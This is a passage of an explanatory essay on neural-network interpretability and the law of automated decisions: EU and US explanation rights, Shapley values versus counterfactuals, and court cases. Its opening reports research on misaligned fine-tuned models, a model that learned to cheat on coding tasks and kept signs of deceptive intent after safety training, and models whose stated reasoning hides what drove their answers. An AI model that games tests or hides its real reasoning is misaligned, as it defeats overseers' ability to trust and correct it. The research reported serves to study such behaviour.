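Even if a few directions carry a trait, trying to delete them from the finished model may not remove it. Nadaf tried three edits to the weights of misaligned models, and all of them failed. One subtracted the persona directions from the changes made by fine-tuning, but they formed only 0.3% of those changes. Another was meant to stop the weights from producing output along those directions. After that edit, adding the persona directions to the activations still produced misalignment at the same strength as before, and about 97% of the persona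 representation remained in the space the edit was meant to clear.

All three edits used similar methods to locate the trait in the weights, so a better method may succeed. The test with added directions is useful either way, because it can show whether an edit has removed a trait or only hidden it.

Changing a finished model's activations works better, but the effect is often only partial. Removing the persona directions while Nadaf's misaligned model answered questions eliminated about a third of its misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its misalignment rate from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. OpenAI's assistant feature did much better, so results depend heavily on the model and the direction.

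Steering a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning can backfire. In one experiment that Nadaf cites, it raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. This fits the logic of preventative steering, since the weights had to compensate for what the steering removed.

Developers can sometimes find a side effect inside a model before it shows in the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad examples, although the misalignment score was still zero. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed the words "fake", "secretly" and "trick". Some of this remained after safety training had made the model's behaviour in chats look normal.

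In both cases, the researchers already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues also searched without the misalignment questions, comparing activations only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 features whose activation had increased most. Someone would still have had to read the list and recognise them as a warning, and would have needed to know which behaviour to measure to test whether they caused harm.

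## Explaining an automated decision to the person affected

Developers can search a model's activations for side effects, but a person refused a loan usually has only a letter. European and American law both entitle that person to more than the result, but neither requires an account of neurons or weights. A company can therefore try to comply by giving a post-hoc explanation computed from the network's inputs and outputs, without examining its internal representations.

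### Credit scores under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the likely consequences.

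The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to exclude credit agencies, because an agency only supplies a score and a lender decides what to do with it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as making a decision. The law firm Bristows adds, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, that the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the judgment left open how much an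 agency has to reveal.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

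An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't satisfy the GDPR, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had done enough. CK went to court again, and the second court appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produce the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year.

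The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. A printout of a network's weights or activations would not meet this standard.

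The judgment also suggests that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is slightly at odds with the words "actually applied", because a company can find out what different data would have done by running the model again, without knowing anything about the procedure inside it.

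Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because it fixed the outcome before an authority or court could weigh the interests in the case.

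### The right in the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Systems in critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

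The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's other duties in July 2026. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, moves only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's consolidated text marks no change to it. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirm that provisions without a special date kept the general date of 2 August 2026.

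People may still find Article 86 hard to use, because a lender could argue that no system listed in Annex III counts as high-risk yet. The rule that classifies those systems as high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. But Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and lawmakers did not postpone it even though they postponed so much else.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed chapter applies, the Act covers its operators only once its design changes significantly. Read literally, this would also exempt a bank from Article 86 if it keeps using its present scoring system. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline to comply, in August 2030.

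Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), takes this to mean that Article 86 won't apply when the GDPR right does. That leaves mainly decisions in which a person makes real use of an AI system's output without simply following it, a category the SCHUFA judgment had already narrowed. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc describes the new right as lingering "in the shadow" of the GDPR's. BEUC has asked for guidelines requiring explanations to be full enough to reveal a breach of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight.

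### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the legislative history from 1976 said that people should learn, for example, that a lender refused them because they had recently changed jobs or had too much debt. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Under the passage quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

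The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explained how this applied to newer models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) stated that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from the regulator's sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately describe the decision.

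Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, shows that it withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* includes the second among the documents withdrawn with it. The circulars only interpreted the law, and the CFPB's withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covered guidance, not the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give specific reasons. However, applicants can no longer cite a current CFPB statement that complexity is no defence.

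### Two answers to one refusal

Suppose that a lender's network gives every applicant a score, and that 640 is the pass mark. An applicant with a low income and a short credit history scores 580. The lender runs the network on the other combinations:

| Applicant | Points lost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 700 | Pass |
| Low income only | 40 | 660 | Pass |
| Short history only | 20 | 680 | Pass |
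| Both | 120 | 580 | Fail |

The two problems cost 60 points separately but 120 together. How much of the 120 is due to income?

One common answer uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. The method adds the problems one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one costs when it arrives. If low income comes first, it costs 40. If it comes second, it raises the loss from 20 to 120, so it costs 100:

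- low income: (40 + 100) / 2 = 70
- short history: (20 + 80) / 2 = 50

The values always add up to the total loss. Each problem's value is the number of points it takes off alone, plus half of the extra 60 points lost when both are present. With 20 facts about an applicant instead of two, there are more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

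A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. To find one, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that brings the score to at least 640. Here, either of two changes would have been enough. A higher income would have raised the applicant's score to 680, and a longer history would have raised it to 660. The CJEU had this kind of information in mind when it mentioned varying the data.

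Both answers are accurate, but they answer different questions and are easy to confuse. A longer history would have added 80 points, but an applicant who reads that the short history lowered the score by 50 points might add 50 to 580, get 630, and conclude that a longer history would not have been enough to pass. The counterfactual is more useful to someone who wants to pass next time or who thinks one of the entries is wrong. But it doesn't show that the network penalises the combination so heavily, which an applicant would need to know to object to the lender's policy.

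### What both answers leave out

Shapley values and counterfactuals depend only on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same scores get the same explanations, however different they are inside. Let L be 1 for a low income and S be 1 for a short history, and let both be 0 otherwise. These two small networks produce exactly the scores in the table:

- Network A: 700 − 40L − 20S − 60 · ReLU(L + S − 1)
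- Network B: 700 − 40 · ReLU(L − S) − 20 · ReLU(S − L) − 120 · ReLU(L + S − 1)

Network A has one neuron for low income, one for short history and one that is active only when an applicant has both problems. It adds three penalties for an applicant with both. Network B treats that applicant as a separate type. Its first two neurons detect people with exactly one of the problems, so both are inactive for this applicant, and the third neuron, which detects the combination, accounts for all 120 points.

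Switching off the combination neuron reveals the difference between the networks, because the applicant's score rises to 640 in network A and to 700 in network B. A list of scores for the four types of applicant could not reveal this difference. In a lender's real network, developers would specify the inputs for income and credit history and train the network to produce the score, but the neurons in between would emerge from training without developers choosing what they represent.

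With more inputs, what a network represents could matter a good deal. A neuron like the one in network B might also respond to an applicant's postcode and previous addresses, and come to represent people who have recently moved to the country. Shapley values would divide its effect among income, history, postcode and addresses, each with a modest share, and would not show that the neuron represents recent immigrants. To find such a representation, someone would have to examine the activations, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, and then test it by patching, neither of which an applicant can do with only a letter.

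For images, the list of inputs is even less informative. A map of the pixels that most affected a pneumonia prediction could show that a network relied on the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. It would help much less with the networks described earlier that could recognise the hospital from almost any part of the image, because highlighted lung tissue looks the same whether the network is using signs of disease or signs of the scanner.

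### Choosing among valid explanations

Shapley values also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The values of 70 and 50 come from a comparison with someone who has neither problem. If the lender instead compares the applicant with other young people, all of whom have short histories, the starting score is 680, and low income accounts for the entire loss of 100 points. If the comparison is with other people on low incomes, short history accounts for the entire loss of 80 points. Each comparison is legitimate, but the main reason for the refusal is low income in the first two and short history in the third.

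American law allows some of this variation. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender identify the main reasons by finding the factors where the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. The lender could truthfully list income first if it used the averages for people who only just passed, say 30 and 25, or credit history first if it used the averages for all applicants, say 35 and 45.

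Disagreement is also common in practice. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on tabular data, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most and in what order. One measure was the share of top features that two methods had in common, so two lists of three features that shared two would score 2/3. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met this problem in their work. There was no established way to resolve it, and many relied on a favourite method.

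Counterfactuals vary as well, because they depend on how the size of a change is measured. One method might treat an extra €2,000 of income as a smaller change than another year of credit history, while another might do the opposite. In 2023, Brughmans, Melis and Martens compared 12 ways of generating counterfactuals on 40 datasets and found high levels of disagreement. They also showed that someone with several counterfactuals to choose from could often include or leave out a particular feature. If either a different postcode or a slightly higher income would have reversed a refusal, a lender could mention only the income.

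In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Katja Langenbucher and Kevin Bauer, professors in Frankfurt, criticize the Dun & Bradstreet judgment mainly because only the company can run the model, and it has an interest in choosing examples that make its decisions look good. Neither the applicant nor an outside expert can easily tell what the company has left out. Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral body, probably a public one, that would examine the model and produce standard explanations without revealing the company's secrets.

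A company could even design a model to mislead the explanation method. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that made decisions by race on real data, but for which LIME and SHAP produced harmless explanations. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one case, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both test a model on artificial variations of a person's data, many of which look unlike any real person's. The classifiers detected these variations and applied a harmless rule to them. The experiment shows that an explanation made only from a model's outputs is no more reliable than the choice of inputs used to produce it, though it doesn't show that any lender has built such a model.

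Langenbucher and Bauer also object that the CJEU has denied experts the formula they would need to check an explanation. That may be too pessimistic. The court held that a formula is not a sufficient explanation for the person affected, and its rule on trade secrets lets authorities and courts obtain protected details. But most people who receive a misleading letter will never reach a court.

### Reasons from a language model

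A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can take the easier option of asking the model for its reasons. The answer will probably be fluent and specific, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the decision.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked examples before each multiple-choice question. In one test, the correct answer to every example was option A. The models then chose A more often for the new question, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In another test, the models made choices that matched social stereotypes and justified them with other details from the text.

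Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer did better, but not by enough. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked such models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

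These models are old, and the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones. But there is little reason to assume the problem has gone away, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Researchers have also compared a model's explanation directly with its activations. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model said it had added the 6 and the 9 and carried the 1, the method taught in schools. Developers did not design the two pathways, which emerged during training. The explanation presumably came from the many descriptions of addition in the training text, and nothing in training had required it to match the pathways.

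A lender can check stated reasons without looking inside the model. The lender changes one fact in an application, such as the applicant's name or postcode, and runs the model many times on both versions. If the change makes refusals less frequent but the stated reasons never mention that fact, the reasons are incomplete. This check uses the same logic as a counterfactual, and like a counterfactual it can only find influences that somebody thought to test.

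### Whether outside explanations are enough

Supporters of post-hoc explanations appeal to the purpose of the law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2017, before the GDPR applied, that counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it and change their behaviour to get a better result, without explaining how the model works internally. The CJEU likewise says the main purpose of the right is to enable people to express their view of a decision and contest it. Someone can notice that an agency has the wrong address or date of birth for them without knowing how the agency's model works. People also don't expect a bank manager who refuses a loan to describe the activity of their own neurons.

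This argument is convincing when people dispute the data or want to know what to do next, but weaker when they object to the rule itself. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise discrimination, but a true statement about income can be worse than no explanation if it hides the role of a postcode. The comparison with a bank manager also works less well here, because a customer can question a manager, and a manager doesn't apply one hidden rule to a million people.

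The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a network on every input would be equivalent to the network, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, arguing that the difference is often small or non-existent when the data consist of meaningful columns. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used and whose formula is secret.

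Her first argument applies to summaries of a model's general behavior, but not to a counterfactual, which is a claim about only one alternative case and can be perfectly true. Her second argument is stronger, at least for credit, because an application already consists of columns that people have defined, so a network has less to learn than it does from pixels or text.

People could still disagree about the reasons for a readable model's decision. The table of four scores is a readable model, and its Shapley values differ from its counterfactuals. But nobody has to rely on either one, because the applicant can see in the table that having both problems takes off an extra 60 points and can ask the lender to justify that penalty. The lender would still have to give the applicant a short explanation, since the CJEU doesn't accept a formula on its own, but an expert could check the explanation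 against the complete rule.

For X-rays and free text, readable models are much harder to build. Concept bottlenecks come closest, but their scores can carry hidden information. A hospital may reasonably accept some loss of clarity in exchange for a more accurate network if it tests the network carefully. A lender doesn't have that justification when a table or rule list performs about as well as its network. Using the network would gain the lender little and prevent it from showing an applicant the whole rule.

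## Court review and responsibility for what a network learned

People who don't accept an explanation can ask a court to review the decision or award compensation. What the court can do about a neural network depends on what the law requires the court to establish. Some legal tests concern only results, which anyone with enough records can count. Others depend on why the network produced a result, or on what somebody knew about it.

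| Subject of the test | A question the court might ask | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Does the tool turn down older applicants more often? | The network's outputs for many people |
| Procedure | Did the authority have the power to use the tool, and did it check for bias? | Usually nothing about the network's representations |
| Reasons | Which criteria decided this case, and were they lawful? | What the network represents and how it uses it |
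| State of mind | Did anyone know about the error or intend the result? | What the people behind the network knew |

A network's opacity makes legal tests hardest to apply when they depend on the reasons for a decision. It also complicates tests of knowledge and intent, because developers often don't know what their network has learned.

### Criteria fixed in advance

In 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities make individual decisions solely by algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). The senators who challenged the law objected that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so an authority might not know which rules the algorithm had used.

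The Council upheld the law under strict conditions. The authority must define the rules and criteria in advance, tell people that an algorithm made the decision, and describe its main features if they ask. If it can't do that without revealing a protected secret, it can't let the algorithm decide alone. When someone appeals, officials must reconsider the case without relying only on the algorithm, and a judge can demand details of how it works. The authority must also understand the algorithm well enough to give people a detailed explanation they can follow of how it handled their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval can't be the sole basis for a decision.

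If courts read the ban on self-revising algorithms literally, it doesn't cover most neural networks, because their weights don't change during use. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle, because an authority can have every weight of a network on file and still be unable to say how the network handled one person's case.

The CJEU raised a similar problem in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). EU law requires airlines to pass passengers' booking data to police units, which compare it with "pre-determined" criteria to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or how much each one counts, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*,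 the CJEU was concerned that people would lose their right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The automated checks already made many mistakes. Biltgen (2024) reports in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* that five out of six people the checks identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The CJEU therefore required an official to review every match individually, and gave the official's conclusion priority over the program's result. If the case reaches a court, the judges, and in principle the person concerned, must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them.

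It is unclear whether the ruling excludes a network that developers train once and then freeze. Janneke Gerards, a law professor, calls the passage ambiguous in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Another Verfassungsblog article (2023) calls the scope of the prohibition debatable, and some lawyers treat it as a ban on machine learning in practice. The wording covers only systems that change without human review, but the concern about remedies applies equally to frozen networks, because a traveller flagged by one is no better able to challenge the result than a traveller flagged by a network that updates itself. The broader reading, which also excludes frozen networks, therefore fits the CJEU's reasoning better, though the ruling interprets one directive and doesn't ban neural networks from public decisions in general.

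Gerards also doubts that giving the work back to people would prevent discrimination. Officials who pick criteria from experience may rely on stereotypes, and they may not produce fewer false matches. A trained algorithm can discriminate too, because harmless-looking facts, such as how far someone lives from the airport, can stand in for ethnicity or religion. She has more confidence in the procedural safeguards, such as documentation and access for courts.

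The CJEU objected to unexplained matches long before machine learning became common. In a 2006 case that Biltgen describes, Spain had refused entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database, without giving reasons. The CJEU held that Spain first had to establish whether they posed a genuine and serious threat. Spain could ask Germany why it had entered the alerts, but when a network flags someone, there may be nobody who knows why.

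### Secret formulas in American courts

Two well-known American cases concern formulas that companies kept secret, though neither system was a deep network. In Houston, the school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and low scores could cost teachers their jobs. The teachers couldn't check their scores because the company that owned the model treated its equations and code as trade secrets, and the district didn't check them either. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this denied them due process. The judge left the trade secrets intact, reasoning that if a secret model can't be reconciled with due process, the district should stop using it for such decisions. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

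Eric Loomis was less successful in challenging his Wisconsin prison sentence, for which the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that using the score didn't violate due process, even though the formula was secret. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court required written warnings about the tool's limitations and said a score must not determine a sentence.

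A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure doesn't make a neural network understandable. An expert given the equations for EVAAS could recalculate a teacher's score and see what each part of the formula measured. If a neural network had produced the score, an expert with its weights and the teacher's data could still repeat the calculation exactly and find any wrong entry. That might be enough to answer the Houston teachers' main complaint, that nobody could verify the scores, but it would not show whether the network had learned to mark down teachers in poor neighbourhoods. To find that out, the expert would need to run experiments on the network, and even then several explanations might fit the results.

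### Reviewing the authority instead of the network

Courts can often decide a case by examining what a public authority did. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, which uses software trained on images of faces. The police had never found out whether the software made more mistakes for women or people from ethnic minorities, and its manufacturer wouldn't disclose the details needed to test that. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality, and the police had breached it by not investigating, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the software was biased.

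In 2026, an American court reviewed the use of ChatGPT by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, who had fed it grant applications and used its recommendations to decide which programmes should lose their funding. They had bypassed peer evaluation and a public notice that the law required. The judge found that handing over the decision in this way violated the Administrative Procedure Act and the separation of powers, a finding that did not depend on how ChatGPT represents a grant application.

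An authority can't avoid review by blaming the software, either. Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* describes *Yorston v Attorney General* (2026), a New Zealand case about errors in an automated report of someone's criminal convictions. The Court of Appeal rejected the government's argument that a court couldn't review errors made by an automated system, because retrieving the report was an exercise of executive power and the Ministry of Justice remained responsible for its accuracy. The appeal failed only because the issues no longer had practical consequences. The case evidently didn't depend on machine learning, but *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026), part of a comparison of administrative law in several countries, discusses a hypothetical refusal that could. Under one of the legal systems it covers, an authority must likewise ensure that its decision is lawful, whether the algorithm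 is deterministic or learned from data.

Some courts can also replace the decision. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), from the same comparison, describes a legal system in which an administrative court must decide a recruitment case itself and give its own adequate reasons, rather than simply adopt the algorithm's result. The court then gives the applicant a decision with reasons, although nobody has found out why the network rejected the applicant. This works for one dispute but would be a slow way to correct a network that handles thousands of cases a week.

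Procedural rules are also easy to satisfy formally. The French conditions apply only when an algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so an authority might avoid them by having an official approve every result. European courts and regulators have faced similar arrangements under the GDPR. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, concludes from their decisions that human review doesn't count if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, gave a lecture on where the methods of judicial review suit automated decisions and where they do not yet.

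### Discrimination shown by results

In American employment law, a disparate-impact claim challenges a practice that harms one group much more than another, whatever the employer intended. Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants. Black applicants then pass at 60% of the white rate, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as a warning sign. An employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires, and applicants can reply that a less harmful alternative would work as well.

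A network's opacity doesn't prevent such a claim. Applicants normally have to identify the particular practice that causes the difference, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act lets them challenge the whole process if its elements can't be separated for analysis. So they don't need to find a representation of race in the network, although networks can evidently form one even from X-rays. The employer may have more difficulty. To show that the tool measures what the job requires, it needs evidence that the scores predict job performance, not just a sensible list of criteria.

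*Mobley v. Workday* shows that courts treat outcomes and intentions differently. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, said that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim that Workday had intentionally discriminated, because he hadn't alleged facts from which a court could infer intent. She let the disparate-impact claims go ahead and accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. She didn't decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

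A rejected applicant rarely has figures for everyone else, so these claims depend on getting records from the company. Federal agencies also no longer give them much help, since an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Even when a group's lower pass rate supports a remedy for its members, it doesn't show why the tool rejected any one of them.

### When a network injures someone

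The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they do have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Proving a defect and its effect could be very hard with a neural network, and the directive has two rules that help.

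The first is a duty of disclosure. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The other rule applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows they are likely. Under the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, claimants don't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

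Suppose a network misses a patient's pneumonia at a hospital that supplied none of the training X-rays, and the patient becomes seriously ill. Disclosure might reveal that the manufacturer had pooled X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, and that the network was much less accurate at other hospitals. The patient could use this to argue that a defect was likely, without finding the neurons that recognise a hospital. But a patient who could show only that the network was complicated and opaque and had made a mistake would probably lose, since even a good diagnostic tool misses some cases.

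Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can restrict this defence. A company might argue that nobody could have found an emergent representation inside its network. The argument seems weak where an ordinary test would have exposed the problem, because only the lack of safety has to be discoverable, not the neurons responsible for it. The argument would be stronger for a kind of failure that no researcher had yet observed.

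The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself, so someone refused a loan will have to rely on other laws.

American courts have begun to consider similar claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

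### What the programmer knew

Contract law sometimes depends on what a person knew, but a program doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's platform off from market prices, and the platform then bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's program had offered that price because its programmer had set it as a fallback for when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

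Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known the price was a mistake. No one at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that someone would accept such a price only by mistake, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They found that he hadn't, and B2C2 won on this point. One judge disagreed and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades.

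The judges stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. A neural network with fixed weights is usually deterministic too, unless it includes a random step, as many chatbots do when they choose words. The programmer's knowledge was useful evidence because he had written the fallback price himself. A trained network, however, might learn to make extreme offers when data are missing without anyone knowing. A court that looked only at what the developers knew would then favour those who had tested their network least. The dissenting judge's question avoids this problem because a court can ask it about any trade, whatever made the offer.

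An English fraud case raised the question of whether someone can deceive a machine. Mondaq's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* reports that Denmark's tax authority lost a £1.4 billion claim over dividend tax refunds because the court found that false statements had not misled the authority's automated system into paying. According to the article, companies can still bring such claims, but they must show from their system's design that it relied on the false statement. This is easy to show if a programmer wrote a rule that checks the statement. If a trained network approved the payment, the company could change the statement, run the network again and see whether it still approved the payment.

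### Weights that no human wrote

In a patent dispute, the UK courts have directly considered what kind of thing a trained network is. Emotional Perception AI wanted to patent a system that recommends music with a similar emotional effect to a given song. It trained a network to use measurable properties, such as speed and timbre, to place songs close together when people would describe the songs' moods in similar terms. British and European patent law excludes "programs for computers … as such", and the UK patent office refused the application on this ground in 2022. The company replied that a trained network contains no program.

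The High Court agreed in 2023. As Wolters Kluwer's *Emotionally Yours* explains, the judge accepted that people had programmed the training, for example by setting its objective and choosing a learning algorithm. But the trained network didn't follow code that a programmer had given it. It applied nodes and layers "created by the ANN [artificial neural network] itself". Maling's *It's been emotional* (2023) summarises the idea as a network working at a different level from the code that trains or runs it. Wolters Kluwer objects that this defines programming too narrowly, since the automatic steps in training also result from deliberate programming.

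The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2024. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Examining patent applications involving artificial neural networks* (2024), the court held that the weights and biases are a program because together they instruct a machine to process information in a particular way. The company had pointed out that no human had defined the weights. The court replied, as Bond reports in *AI Is Just a Computer Program After All*, that a computer normally generates the final form of ordinary programs too, when a compiler translates the code people write.

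The comparison with a compiler is only partly convincing. A compiler is supposed to preserve what the programmer wrote, so the programmer can usually say what each part of the result is for. Trained weights are not a translation of something a programmer wrote. The comparison does show that instructions can be a program even if no human typed them, and the Court of Appeal needed only that point.

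In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held on 11 February that a neural network is a computer program. The company had argued that a program is a sequence of logical instructions for a central processor, and that a network contains no such sequence (NIPC Law, *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court*, 2026). The court refused to tie the law to today's digital computers and defined a program as a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data. The program is the whole network, including its connections, activation functions and weights.

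The court saw no justification for a legal distinction between instructions created by a computer and those created by a human, according to IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (2026). The same applies if a manufacturer freezes the weights and builds them into a circuit. CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top* quotes a passage explaining that a program's instructions determine its results even though people may be unable to foresee them.

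Emotional Perception nevertheless won its appeal. The Supreme Court adopted the European Patent Office's approach, under which a claim that involves any hardware is not for a program "as such". The court sent the application back to the patent office, which must still consider whether the invention is new and inventive.

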